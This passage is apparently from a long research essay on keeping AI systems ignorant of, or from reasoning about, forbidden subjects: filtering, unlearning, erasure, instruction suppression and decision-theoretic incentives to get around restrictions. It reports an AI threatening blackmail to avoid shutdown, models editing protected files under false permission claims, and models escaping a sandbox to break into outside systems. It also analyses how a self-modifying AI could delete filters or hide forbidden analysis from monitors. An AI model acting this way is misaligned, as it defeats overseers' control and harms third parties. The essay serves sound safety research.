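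The slowdown grew as model size increased from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, which is encouraging because the method would have to work on much larger models. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few passages that remain in its training data, or from a few examples in its prompt.

Filtering depends on accurate labels. The best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. When Rathi and Radford made it worse by flipping labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They partly remedied this by lowering the filter's threshold, which also removed a lot of harmless text, and then training a larger model on what remained. This works because the remaining text contains almost no medicine but enough of everything else for a large model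 to learn from. However, a model of any given size also becomes worse at permitted subjects.

Rathi and Radford's reference labels came from models far more capable than the ones they trained. The developer of the world's most capable model has no stronger model to do the labelling. The labeller, like any detector, also has to understand the forbidden subject, so it needs guarding too.

### Unlearning, and suppression during training

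Most attempts to remove knowledge start from a finished model. A common unlearning method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), trains the model until forbidden text produces activations pointing in a random direction, while trying to preserve its activations on permitted text. The model then does badly on the forbidden subject. But when Rathi and Radford fine-tuned such a model on medical text, its errors fell steeply almost at once. At 1.8 billion parameters, it needed one-thirteenth as many tokens as a token-filtered model to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model did.

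Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tested whether developers could do better by suppressing the subject while the model is still forming. They removed the most medical 20% of the training text and used the most medical part of it, equal to 5% of the whole collection, as a negative example. Ordinary training adjusts the weights θ to reduce the prediction error ℓ. After every 50 such steps, Glarou and Jaggi took one step that increased the error on medical text. In simplified form, the two steps are

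θ ← θ − η∇ℓ(permitted text)

θ ← θ + cη∇ℓ(medical text),

where η is the step size, ∇ℓ is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and c sets the strength of the suppression.

They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table gives their results for models with about a billion parameters. The middle columns show the increase in each model's error on the correct answers to medical and biology questions before the fine-tuning.

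| Method | Medical questions | Biology questions | Tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression (DETER) | +4.09 | +0.59 | 2.09 million |

The unlearned model looked the most ignorant of medicine before fine-tuning, but it recovered after only 0.15 million tokens, so its initial score was a poor guide to how long its ignorance would last. Glarou and Jaggi saw the same thing in a variant of their method that shared some internal bookkeeping between the two kinds of training step. The variant made the model look far more ignorant, but nearly all of the extra ignorance disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning.

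Suppression during training took 2.09 million tokens to undo, about 20 times as many as document filtering alone, which took 0.10 million, or roughly the length of a novel. This advantage grew with model size, from about 3 times in the smallest models. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only 0.010% of the model's pretraining data.

These figures look much worse than those in *Deep Ignorance*, where 305 million tokens did not undo the filtering, but the two experiments measured different things. Medicine is broad and overlaps with biology, so the permitted text already contains much of what a model needs, whereas WMDP-Bio tests specialised facts. A model can also get better at predicting medical papers partly by learning how their authors write. On medical questions, the suppressed model was still behind the filtered one after a longer attack, although by then it had lost its lead over the token-filtered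 model.

### Erasing a concept inside the network

The other approach leaves the knowledge in the weights and interferes when the model is about to use it. Researchers can often find a direction v in a layer's activations, h, that goes with a concept. If v has length one, they can erase the concept by removing the part of h that lies along v:

h′ = h − (h·v)v.

Researchers can also steer the model by adding a multiple α of the concept's direction v to the activation h, giving h′ = h + αv. A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative α weakens it.

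For example, suppose the activations are h = (3, 4), and the first number represents the programmer Ana. Setting that number to zero to erase her gives (0, 4). But if the second number is always one more than the first, the network can still recover the 3 from the 4. In 2023 Nora Belrose and colleagues proved that erasure prevents every linear classifier, which only weighs and adds the numbers, from detecting a concept exactly when the average activations are the same whether or not the concept is present. They also gave a formula for the smallest change that achieves this. The later layers of a network can do more than weigh and add, so they may still recover the concept.

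Even a successful erasure may affect only some of the ways a model uses a concept. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by a team at Anthropic in July 2026, identifies, for each word in a Claude model's vocabulary, the internal pattern that makes the model more likely to say that word later. The team gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked, the model said the language was French and named Victor Hugo, instead of Gabriel García Márquez, as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still detect an inserted French sentence.

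The team found a similar split in how a Claude model counts characters. The model can break lines of text at a consistent width, which requires some record of how long each line is. When the team replaced the pattern for a line length in the forties with one for a length in the sixties, the model reported the wrong length but kept breaking lines in the same place. When it was only breaking lines, the line length did not appear among these patterns.

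In the laboratory, erasing Ana from the patterns the model can report might therefore stop it from discussing her or reasoning about her step by step. The model could still write plans that suit her, using processing that the erasure does not affect, such as the planner's running score of successful features. An overseer who looked for Ana in the reportable patterns would find nothing and might conclude that the restriction was working.

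Removing more of these patterns does more damage. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that when the team deleted a model's most active patterns at every point, the model still spoke fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its ability to reason in several steps fell almost to zero. Preventing a model from thinking in general is therefore easier than preventing it from thinking about one subject.

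Erasure can also make a model more dangerous. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant that learns that an executive plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. The unmodified model never tried to blackmail him, and internal patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active as it read the emails. When researchers switched off the patterns associated with being tested, the model threatened blackmail in some runs. Recognising that the situation might be staged seems to have been part of the reason it behaved well. A developer who excludes a subject cannot assume that the model's other decisions will stay the same.

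### Telling a model not to think about something

The easiest way to restrict a model is to instruct it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (first released in 2025), Lindsey (2026) tested this on nine of Anthropic's Claude models. He asked each model to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and in other runs told it not to think about the word. He then measured how closely the model's activations matched the pattern for that word.

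The models represented the word less strongly when told not to think about it than when told to, but most still represented it more strongly than unrelated words that weren't mentioned. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as a direct instruction. In Claude Opus 4.1, the representation faded by the last layer, so the word was active inside the network without affecting the sentence. The gap between "think" and "don't think" was usually larger in older, less capable models, so this kind of control does not simply improve as models become more capable.

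The Anthropic team's 2026 paper repeated the test with its newer method. Without any instruction, the concept almost never appeared among the model's reportable patterns. Telling the model to ignore the concept made it appear more often, though less often than telling the model to focus on it. "Don't think about" suppressed the concept less well than "ignore", and merely mentioning the concept could activate it almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it. When suppression failed, the words "damn" and "failure" often appeared among the patterns too.

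People show a similar effect. In 1987 the psychologist Daniel Wegner and his colleagues asked volunteers not to think of a white bear, and it kept coming to mind. Several groups have looked for the same effect in other language models. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that a suppressed concept was harder to recover from a model's activations than one the prompt simply mentioned, but far easier to recover than one that was absent. Only a few parts of the network showed the stronger human effect, in which suppression makes a thought more accessible than usual. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and Tandon, 2025) found that a concept rebounded right after an instruction not to mention it. The rebound was stronger when longer or more meaningful text followed the instruction, and weaker when the text was repetitive. This matters for agents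 because they work through long documents after reading their instructions.

Other measurements suggest that instructions to suppress a concept work better. Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, tested 25 models with publicly available weights and found that most could reduce a concept to about the level it has when no instruction is given, though rarely clearly below it. The difference may come partly from the method, because Lindsey measured only how closely the direction of the activations matched the concept, while Kowalski and colleagues also counted their strength. In one model that they examined closely, the activations still pointed towards the suppressed concept but became weaker, which brought the total back down.

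On either measure, an instruction to ignore a subject at best returns a model to where it would have been if nobody had mentioned the subject. Telling a model not to consider Ana puts her in the prompt, which is the simplest form of the pointer problem. Developers could avoid this by naming only the permitted subject, for instance by telling the model to consider only the chemistry. These experiments did not test that kind of instruction, and it would not stop the model from drawing inferences from the plans themselves.

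### Three experiments from a forum

The forum commenter who classified the kinds of entanglement in 2021 also proposed three experiments on image-recognition networks. Each involves two kinds of image, here called cats and dogs.

One commenter proposed an experiment in which researchers would train a network to recognise everything while a second network tried to tell cats from dogs using the first one's activations. Whenever the second network succeeded, the researchers would adjust the first to make the second fail. The commenter wanted to know whether the first network could stay excellent at everything else. Yanai Elazar and Yoav Goldberg had already run a similar experiment on text in 2018, training networks to hide facts such as an author's race or gender from an opponent network. By the end of training, the opponent did no better than chance. But a new classifier trained afterwards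 on the same activations did considerably better than chance, so the networks had learned to beat one opponent without removing the information.

The commenter also expected that a network would need little extra training to tell cats from dogs again. Researchers have since run similar tests many times, using subjects such as medicine instead of images. Rapid recovery after unlearning is weak evidence of entanglement, because the knowledge may still have been in the weights, so filtered models are a better test. The filtered medical models in *DETER* recovered after training on a novel's length of text, which fits the commenter's prediction, although the filter had surely missed some medicine. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did not relearn specialised biology as easily. These results suggest that entanglement is strong for broad subjects and weaker for narrow, factual ones.

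The remaining proposal starts with an ordinary classifier that tells cats from dogs. Researchers would train a second network so that nobody could predict the classifier's activations from the second network's, then check whether the second network could still tell the animals apart. The commenter expected that it could, because defining a forbidden thought by how one system represents it does not rule out that thought in another system. No closely similar experiment seems to have been published.

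Rathi and Radford produced something like the blindness the commenter had in mind by keeping both kinds of example out of the training data. Their filtered models were poor at telling neurology text from infectious disease text. They could still tell medical text from other text almost as well as an unfiltered model, probably because all medical text was equally unfamiliar. Developers can therefore train such a model to decline medical questions, and the model trained with blank markers in place of the filtered text learned to do so better than an unfiltered one.

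### What a self-modifying system could spend

These experiments are mostly designed around a person who obtains a model's weights and wants to recover the missing knowledge. A system that can modify itself has the same access to its weights, and it may also have search tools and a lot of computing power.

Suppression is the easiest restriction for a self-modifying system to remove. An instruction is a line in a prompt, and steering or erasure is usually a few lines of code that run alongside the network, so a system that can edit its scaffold can easily delete any of them. Unlearning is only slightly harder to undo, and the system could undo it by accident. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles was enough to defeat circuit breaking, so a system that trains itself on everyday text to improve its writing might recover knowledge that its developers thought they had removed.

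Filtered models recovered none of the missing knowledge from ordinary text. How ignorant they remain depends on how much forbidden text the system could obtain and how long it could train on it. The attack by O'Brien and colleagues took 17 hours on two processors, which would cost about $100 at $3 per processor-hour. It used 305 million tokens, about one part in 1,800 of what the model had read in pretraining. A system with 1% of its developers' original training budget could train on 18 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues did not test an attack of that length, so their results don't show how much of the ignorance would remain.

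They expected good data to be a bigger obstacle than computation. Building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and really dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. This estimate assumes that people do the work. An agent that needed ten seconds per document would process 24,453 documents in about 68 hours, and fifty copies would take less than an hour and a half. The models of Rathi and Radford suggest that such an agent could recognise the subject's literature without understanding it, though it might struggle to tell sound documents from unsound ones. For subjects that nobody has published on, the system would have to infer the facts or run experiments.

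But a system with web access has little need to retrain itself, since the filtered models could already use facts from an abstract in their prompt. O'Brien and colleagues are not very worried about people misusing this, because someone who can find the information through the model could also find it without the model. This argument does not apply when developers want the AI itself to remain ignorant, because a system that must not model its programmers could read about them online.

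Filtering can therefore keep a self-modifying system ignorant only if someone also controls what it reads and when it trains. Filtering still gives overseers an advantage over suppression. A training run on hundreds of millions of tokens of virology takes hours and shows up in a computing cluster's records, so overseers have a chance to stop it. A deleted line of code or a single web search for a paper is much easier to miss.

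## When a restricted system has reasons to get around the restriction

Whether a system would make that web search depends partly on how much it would gain from the answer. Decision theory can be used to calculate this gain for an ideal agent, which always picks the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Real systems only approximate such an agent, but the calculation shows which restrictions they would have reason to get around as they come closer to it.

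In the chemistry laboratory example, the AI must not analyse Ana, who reviews its plans. Suppose she wants a detailed plan on half of all days and a brief one on the others, and let H be the kind she wants today. A detailed or brief plan scores 10 if it matches H and 0 if it doesn't. The AI can also submit a routine plan, which she always accepts and which scores 6. Without knowing H, the AI expects to score 5 by guessing, so it submits the routine plan. If it knew H, it would always score 10, which is 4 more than the routine plan.

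### Good's theorem

In 1967 the mathematician I. J. Good proved that this value can never be negative, so an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by learning something for free before it chooses. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024), the philosopher Frank Ramsey had already left a proof in an unpublished note, the logician Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931, and the statistician L. J. Savage had proved the result independently in 1954.

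The proof takes a few lines. Let P(e) be the probability that an observation has the result e, and EU(a|e) the expected utility of an act a given that result. An agent that chooses without looking has to pick one act for all results, so it expects

max over a of Σ P(e) · EU(a|e).

An agent that looks first can pick a different act for each result, so it expects

Σ P(e) · max over a of EU(a|e).

Both sums run over all results. Let a* be the best act for an agent that doesn't look. An agent that looks can still choose a* whatever the result, so its best act is at least as good for each result, and therefore on average. In the laboratory, the expected value is 6 without looking and ½ · 10 + ½ · 10 = 10 with looking. Looking is strictly better whenever some possible result would make another act better than a*.

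Good extended this to evidence that an agent already has. Consulting one's own records is also an observation, so an agent gains from using whatever it remembers if doing so takes almost no effort. This applies to a model that has learned Ana's reviews but whose developers have trained it not to use them.

The theorem rests on several assumptions. *Don't Look Now*, by Ahmed and Salow, stresses that "free" excludes every cost, including time and lost opportunities. If the AI needs a day of computing to work out what Ana wants, the information isn't free. Looking must also not affect the events that success depends on, so the theorem doesn't apply if Ana becomes stricter after noticing that the AI has read her calendar. Finally, the agent must be sure that it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability and then choose the best act.

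Even with these assumptions, philosophers have found possible exceptions to the theorem. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock with one hand and 60 possible positions. A glance tells you the hand's position only to within one step. You can bet that the position is odd or even, and each bet costs 60 cents and pays $1 if you win. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of these are even, so you bet on even and lose. You would lose in the same way at every position, so it's better not to look. The example assumes that you can't tell exactly what evidence you have received, and this assumption is controversial. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that the theorem also fails for agents with imprecise beliefs or desires. Wheeler sums up the traditional reply that every supposed exception involves a hidden cost of learning.

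These cases give builders little help, because an AI that can look up what Ana wants in a file doesn't have to estimate it, the way someone reading an unmarked clock has to estimate the time.

### Which facts are worth knowing

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, describe a test from earlier work in decision theory that lets a designer predict which facts an agent might benefit from knowing. The test uses a causal influence diagram, a network of arrows showing how an agent's decision, its utility and other variables affect one another. An arrow from a variable to the decision means the agent sees that variable before it chooses. A variable X has value of information if adding an arrow from X to the decision would raise the highest expected utility the agent can reach.

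The test applies to any variable that the decision doesn't itself affect. The designer adds the arrow from X and asks whether X could still give information about the utility to an agent that knows its own decision and everything else it observes. Information can travel along a path of arrows unless something stops it:

- If X affects W and W affects the utility, knowing W stops the information.
- If W affects both X and the utility, knowing W also stops it.
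- If X and the utility-relevant variable both affect W, information passes only when the agent knows W or something that W affects.

X has no value to the agent under any payoffs if every path is blocked, but it is valuable under at least some payoffs if a path is open. Everitt and colleagues proved that no test based on the diagram alone can do better.

Their example is a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In the diagram, race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the quality of education, and education affects grades. Gender affects none of these, so the model has a reason to use the school but not gender. Race would add nothing to the predictions, because the model already has the school. But its best predictions still vary with race, because the school does. The university can prevent this by withholding the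 school from the model. By the same test, however, race would then become useful to the model, because it would carry information about grades that the model no longer gets from the school.

The laboratory faces the same trade-off. Suppose the AI may see whether the meeting room next to Ana's office is booked, and that this proxy matches H 90% of the time. Acting on the proxy yields 9 on average, so the proxy is worth 3 and learning H itself would add only 1. If the laboratory forbids the proxy too, the AI predicts Ana less well, but learning H is worth 4 again. Permitting a crude model can therefore remove three-quarters of the reason to build a better one. This supports the Arbital design that sends questions about people to approved crude models. The design helps only if those models are harmless, and a model that is right 90% of the time may not be.

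An open path shows only that a fact could be valuable. If the routine plan yielded 10, H would have no value, although the diagram would be the same. The test also covers only a single decision, so a designer who applies it to an agent that acts repeatedly must make assumptions about its later choices.

A designer who calculates the value of each signal separately can also wrongly conclude that the AI has no reason to collect any of them. A signal that matches H 55% of the time is worth nothing by itself, because acting on it yields 5.5 on average, less than the routine plan. But about 350 such signals, if their errors are independent, identify H about 97% of the time and are together worth about 3.7.

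### Penalties and the nearest unblocked strategy

An obvious response is to penalise forbidden analysis. Suppose the laboratory detects it with probability d and then subtracts F from the AI's score. This deters an agent that weighs expected costs only if

d · F > V,

where V is the value of the analysis. With a 50% chance of detection and a penalty of 10, the expected cost is 5, so the AI leaves H alone. If the laboratory triples every payoff, H is worth 12 and the same penalty fails. When the AI may use the meeting-room proxy, the penalty works until payoffs are five times as large as at the start. But if the AI can push the chance of detection below 40%, and it has no proxy, the penalty fails even at the original stakes. The laboratory could raise the penalty in line with the stakes, but it would need to know how much the AI could gain.

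An AI that is penalised enough for one kind of analysis may switch to another. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes the general problem. When designers exclude an AI's best option, its next-best option is often a very similar one that the exclusion doesn't cover. In the article's example, an AI with the goal of making people happy plans to give them heroin, so its programmers subtract 100 points for that. As the AI becomes more capable, it moves on to cocaine, then to research on a drug that isn't on the list, then to building a separate machine to administer heroin, and then to paying people to do it. The programmers forbid each plan, and each fix seems to work until the AI can think of more options.

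If the AI in the laboratory lost the 90% proxy, it might turn to one that is right 80% of the time, which is worth 2, and then to one that is right 70% of the time, which is worth 1. It would have a reason to continue unless the remaining signals, even in combination, could never make it more than 60% sure of H. Improving the routine plan may be easier than removing all these signals. If that plan paid 9, knowing H would be worth 1 and the 90% proxy would be worth nothing.

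The problem arises only if the AI searches for options that achieve a result and there are too many relevant options to list. A rule against playing in the centre of a noughts-and-crosses board has no loophole, because anyone can check all nine squares. The AI must also lack an exact account of what its designers value. Arbital concludes that listing permitted strategies is safer than listing forbidden ones.

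Christiano agreed with the basic argument but thought it mainly showed that nobody should build such a system. He called an AI that maximises a goal minus an ad hoc penalty "totally doomed", and expected reasonable developers to explore other designs. The article's author replied that they probably disagreed about whether advanced AI would search for the best of many options. If it doesn't, the problem is less likely to arise. But developers recreate the conditions for it when they score an agent on results and then add rules about what it may think about.

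### A barrier, a cost or a preference

A restriction can work against an agent's goals, enter its calculations as a cost, or be one of its goals.

Knowing H is still worth 4 to the agent when a barrier, such as a sandbox or a locked file, is in place, so the agent has a reason to get past the barrier if it would lose less than 4 by doing so. Its builders must therefore keep the barrier stronger than the agent's ability to defeat it, including any ability it gains later.

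A penalty like the one above gives the agent a reason to comply if the expected penalty is high enough. But because the penalty depends on detection, it also gives the agent a reason to hide what it does.

Someone who prefers not to know something has that preference whether or not anyone would catch them looking. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography who would enjoy the novel more. A free plot summary would reveal the villain and spoil the novel, so the person rationally refuses to look. Schwarz presents this as a counterexample to Good's theorem, but a commenter replied that reading a novel with and without knowing the ending are different acts, which would leave the theorem intact. On either view, the person has no reason to read the summary secretly. Yudkowsky had this kind of preference in mind when he required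 that a reflectively stable exclusion make the AI not want to model the excluded subject.

A fixed-strength preference for not knowing H still fails when the stakes rise. If the AI values not knowing H at 5, tripling the payoffs makes learning H worth more than that. Builders could give the preference absolute priority, but then the AI would accept any loss to avoid the smallest chance of learning H. It might refuse to read Ana's safety warnings in case they revealed what kind of plan she wanted. A preference against trying to learn H would be less disruptive, because the AI could still read the warnings for other reasons.

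The wording of the preference also matters. If the AI only prefers not to know H itself, it can ask another system that knows H to choose the plan, and collect 10 while staying ignorant of H. Whether an AI would keep such a preference when it rewrites itself is a separate question.

### When there is no pressure

Some restrictions give an AI no reason to get around them. An AI that plans chemistry experiments gains nothing from knowing who won a chess tournament in 1950, so it has no reason to get around a ban on chess history. It also has no reason to get around a ban on a relevant fact if knowing that fact would never change its choice.

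A developer can also make the objective indifferent to a fact. If the laboratory scored each plan by its simulated yield, whether or not Ana approved it, H would have no effect on the score. The laboratory would have to score every plan this way. If it used the yield of the real experiment instead, H would matter again, because Ana's approval decides whether the experiment runs. But an AI scored on simulated yield would no longer try to write plans that Ana accepts, so the laboratory would run fewer experiments.

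A short horizon weakens the AI's reason to get around the restriction when information takes time to collect. Suppose the AI could spend a day learning a habit of Ana's that reveals H every morning. If today's plan is due in an hour and the AI's objective covers nothing later, knowing the habit is worth nothing. If the objective covers the next 100 plans, knowing it is worth 400. But a short horizon doesn't help when the AI can learn H immediately, since knowing H is worth 4 for today's plan alone.

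These escapes are less available when the restricted facts are about an AI's overseers, because overseers can stop the system or change its task, which affects almost any goal it pursues over a long period. A ban on analysing virology may give an accounting system no reason to get around it, but a ban on modelling its overseers could give it one.

### Distant superintelligences

Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should not think about alien superintelligences is a harder case than it first seems. Arbital notes that no known task requires an AI of limited scope to think about them. Excluding them should also do little damage to the AI's other knowledge. But a capable AI would naturally think about them when it asked, for example, why we see no other civilisations (the Fermi paradox). Builders would have to remove that reason to think about aliens as well as the topic itself.

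Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* describes a danger for an AI whose goal is to do what the people typing its instructions want. Suppose a superintelligence too far away ever to contact Earth runs a trillion simulations of AIs like this one. The AI can't tell whether it is the original or a simulation. If it considers itself equally likely to be any of them, it gives itself about one chance in a trillion of being the AI on Earth. It then concludes that the simulator is the real source of its instructions and tries to do what the simulator wants. By using a small amount of computing power, the simulator might gain control over a civilisation's future. The AI and the simulator never communicate, so the harm comes entirely from the AI's own reasoning about the simulator.

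The attack works by default under three conditions:

- The AI reasons about what causes its experiences, including the possibility that it is a simulation.
- It expects distant superintelligences to care about what happens here, and to treat their decisions as logically linked to its predictions of them.
- Its goal depends on its beliefs about its environment in a way that such beliefs can subvert.

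The last condition affects the exclusion by changing the result of the value-of-information test. If the AI's payoff has nothing to do with simulators, it gains nothing by thinking about them. If its goal refers to whoever causes its experiences, a simulator would determine what counts as success, so information about the simulator would be among the most valuable the AI could have. The systems that most need to avoid thinking about distant superintelligences therefore have the strongest incentive to do so. Arbital also advises caution about any design in which the AI's beliefs about its environment can cause a catastrophe without being checked against something it directly senses.

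The forum post *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* argues that the exclusion would fail even in an AI with good goals. In its scenario, builders give a slightly superhuman AI a narrow task. The AI reads Vernor Vinge's *True Names*, a story about hackers hunting an opponent whose identity they don't know, and realises that it can't assume its creators are who they seem to be. It then notices a block whenever it tries to think about distant superintelligences in relation to its values. The obvious explanation is that its creators installed the block to protect it, but a hostile superintelligence might have taken control, installed the block and be posing as humanity. The AI feels obliged to rule this out, so it removes the block. The post calls exclusions "metastable", meaning that they last only until something disturbs them.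 It recommends making the AI's own reasoning robust to such threats, though its author has no idea how to do that.

The scenario requires a partial block, because an AI that couldn't think about distant superintelligences at all couldn't suspect one of installing anything. It might still notice a gap, but it would suspect a human attacker, which is a more realistic worry and easier to investigate. The block is also poor evidence of an alien attack. Such an attack works through the AI's thoughts about the simulator, so the simulator would want to encourage those thoughts at first. It would benefit from a block only after taking control, if it wanted to avoid discovery.

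Removing the block also has a cost. Let p be the AI's probability that the block is hostile, L the loss from leaving a hostile block in place, and C the loss from removing a genuine one. Removal makes sense only if

p · L > (1 − p) · C.

If the losses are equal, the AI should remove the block only when it thinks a hostile origin is more likely than not. If p is one in a thousand, L has to be more than 999 times C to justify removal. The post's claim of a moral obligation to eliminate the suspicion assumes a ratio close to that. The AI could also ask its builders or check who changed its code, which could reveal a human attacker but not a simulator who controls everything the AI sees. The argument is a good reason not to leave a capable AI with an unexplained block, but it does not show that the AI would remove the block by default.

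A commenter on the post asked how the AI could know that the simulator exists. The commenter argued that if every possible world exists, there are also other simulators that want the AI to do different things, and that the AI can't learn what this one wants. The author answered that the AI could pick up on hints. The commenter objected that no hint can reach the original AI on Earth, and that an exact copy can't receive one either. An AI that did receive hints would know it was in a simulation, which would remove the uncertainty the threat depends on. The author replied that many intelligent people take seriously Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a simulation, so a superintelligence probably would too. The commenter didn't rule out being simulated, and accepted that an AI should take the possibility into account if the copies really outnumber the original. An AI might therefore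 worry about being simulated without knowing what to do about it.

Christiano doubted the exclusion for a simpler reason. He thought it "pretty futile" to try to stop sophisticated AI systems from considering these scenarios if humans can imagine them. He preferred to limit the damage. People can correct an AI's mistakes if its beliefs about simulations cause only a few, provided that a few mistakes can't be catastrophic. But an AI that is 99.999% sure it is in a simulation could make tens of thousands of mistakes. Christiano considered this a failure of learning, because after a hundred wrong predictions the AI should conclude that it isn't in a simulation. The reply was that simulating an early AI takes very few resources, so a distant superintelligence might really run the copies. In that case, a method that only corrects false beliefs might not help.

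Some of the disagreement is about how an ideal reasoner would assign probabilities. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* considers a theoretical predictor that treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about its data and gives shorter programs more weight. The paper describes coming to accept that simulators might in principle influence such a predictor, but finds the requirements demanding. The simulators' universe needs simple laws and must produce intelligent life fairly early. Its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other worlds and have enormous computing power, and the predictor must be able to reason about them. Their hypothesis also becomes less likely as time passes without any interference. The paper's guess is that the problem probably doesn't arise in practice, partly because any real system could only approximate this predictor.

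The exclusion would hinder a chemistry AI so little that even a speculative threat might justify it. Christiano's doubt that the exclusion would hold is a better reason not to depend on it than the threat being speculative.

### How closely present models fit the theory

Present language models often fail to collect information even when it is free and permitted, which weakens the pressure that Good's theorem predicts. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked models to build the tallest possible tower from two of three to five blocks. The models could measure each block as often as they liked, with a random error of about 10%. The researchers scored how fully each model used its abilities:

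GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

A score of 1 means full use and 0 means no better than random. Most models fell short of 1, especially when they had to gather information, and they often took too few measurements. Prompts urging them to try harder helped only somewhat. The models were from early 2025 or earlier and much weaker than today's, so the shortfall may now be smaller.

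Software around a model can also supply abilities the model lacks. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand and Pepe, 2025) found that many language-model agents asked less informative questions than people in a game where players question a partner before choosing targets. Adding methods for choosing better questions and moves raised a weak model's win rate against humans from 8% to 82%. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) had agents compare the expected gain from asking a user a question with the burden on the user. This method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in four kinds of task, including medical diagnosis and flight booking. A system that improves its own scaffold could add a similar calculation because it raises performance, and would then also have a way to estimate the value of a forbidden answer.

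Models usually comply with an explicit restriction, but a claim of permission can change that. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) tested two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on the harmless job of checking a server's free disk space. Both models always finished the job unless the server displayed a notice telling agents not to proceed, in which case they always stopped. When the instructions claimed that the owner had authorised the check, GPT-4o, the more capable model, went ahead despite the notice.

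Zhang (2026), in *The Troy Moment*, tested three newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on programming tasks that they could not complete without changing a protected file. In 150 runs without a false claim of permission, no model changed the file, even when it learned that another agent had already done so. In 52 runs with such a claim, models changed the file three times, or about 6%. With the false claim, Sol changed the file in two of seven runs when its tools made editing easy, and in none of seven when they made it harder. This difference is consistent with convenience affecting the decision, but there were too few runs to be confident.

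These tests restricted the models' actions, not their analysis. Neither test varied how much the model stood to gain, so they don't show whether a model would still comply if it had more to gain. Apparent permission did change the models' behaviour, which suggests that training had given them something closer to a preference for following rules than a penalty for breaking them.

Barriers have a worse record. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking internal cybersecurity tests got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and described the intrusion as a by-product of their attempts to solve the tests. OpenAI's explanation, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), includes a section headed "Difficult tasks without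 a safe exit". The laboratory example shows why a safe exit matters. Without the routine plan, the AI can only guess, and the value of knowing H rises from 4 to 5. If the laboratory instead gave the AI a reward of 9 for stopping and reporting that it couldn't tell which plan to submit, the value would fall to 1.

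## Whether a restriction survives self-modification

An AI that can rewrite itself can more easily leave a restriction out of its next version than break it. A restriction meets Yudkowsky's condition of reflective stability if the system would keep it even when able to remove it. There is a strong theoretical reason to expect a system to preserve its goals when it modifies itself, but that reason does not directly cover restrictions.

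### What goal preservation protects

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a capable AI will usually protect its goals from change. If someone altered a book-loving agent to enjoy burning books, for example, its future self would destroy the books it now wants to collect, which would be a disaster by its current standards. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal.

Goal preservation protects only what the agent values. In the chemistry laboratory, the AI must not analyse Ana, who reviews its plans, and its goal is a high score for each plan. The routine plan scores 6, and a plan tailored to Ana scores 10. If engineers enforce the restriction with a filter around the planner, the AI judges a version of itself without the filter by the same goal, and that version scores 4 points higher. The AI can therefore delete the filter without changing its goal.

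Making the restriction part of the goal changes the result, but only if the agent judges its own future in the right way. Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Marcus Hutter worked this out formally in 2016. To apply their analysis to the laboratory, suppose the AI's goal subtracts 100 points for modelling Ana, and the AI considers deleting that penalty. It could evaluate the deletion in three ways:

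- It scores the future by whatever goal it will have by then. The penalty will be gone, so it expects 10 and deletes the penalty.
- It scores the future by its present goal but ignores how the deletion will change its behaviour. It expects 6 either way, so it may delete the penalty by accident.
- It scores the future by its present goal and foresees that it will start modelling Ana. It expects 10 − 100 = −90 and keeps the penalty.

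Everitt and his co-authors proved that an agent of the last kind can be able to modify itself without coming to harm by its own standards, provided it chooses perfectly. Jakub Tětek, Marek Sklenka and Tomáš Gavenčiak later showed that the guarantee fails for agents that make mistakes. Their errors can compound until a system drifts away from the right goal it began with.

An AI also preserves the goal it has, which may differ from the one its builders meant. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) gives an example. Researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a game where chests always outnumbered keys. When they moved it to a game with twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, because it had learned to value keys. Similarly, a system that learns to avoid Ana from examples that all mention her by name might learn to avoid only her name,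 and it would then preserve that narrower aversion.

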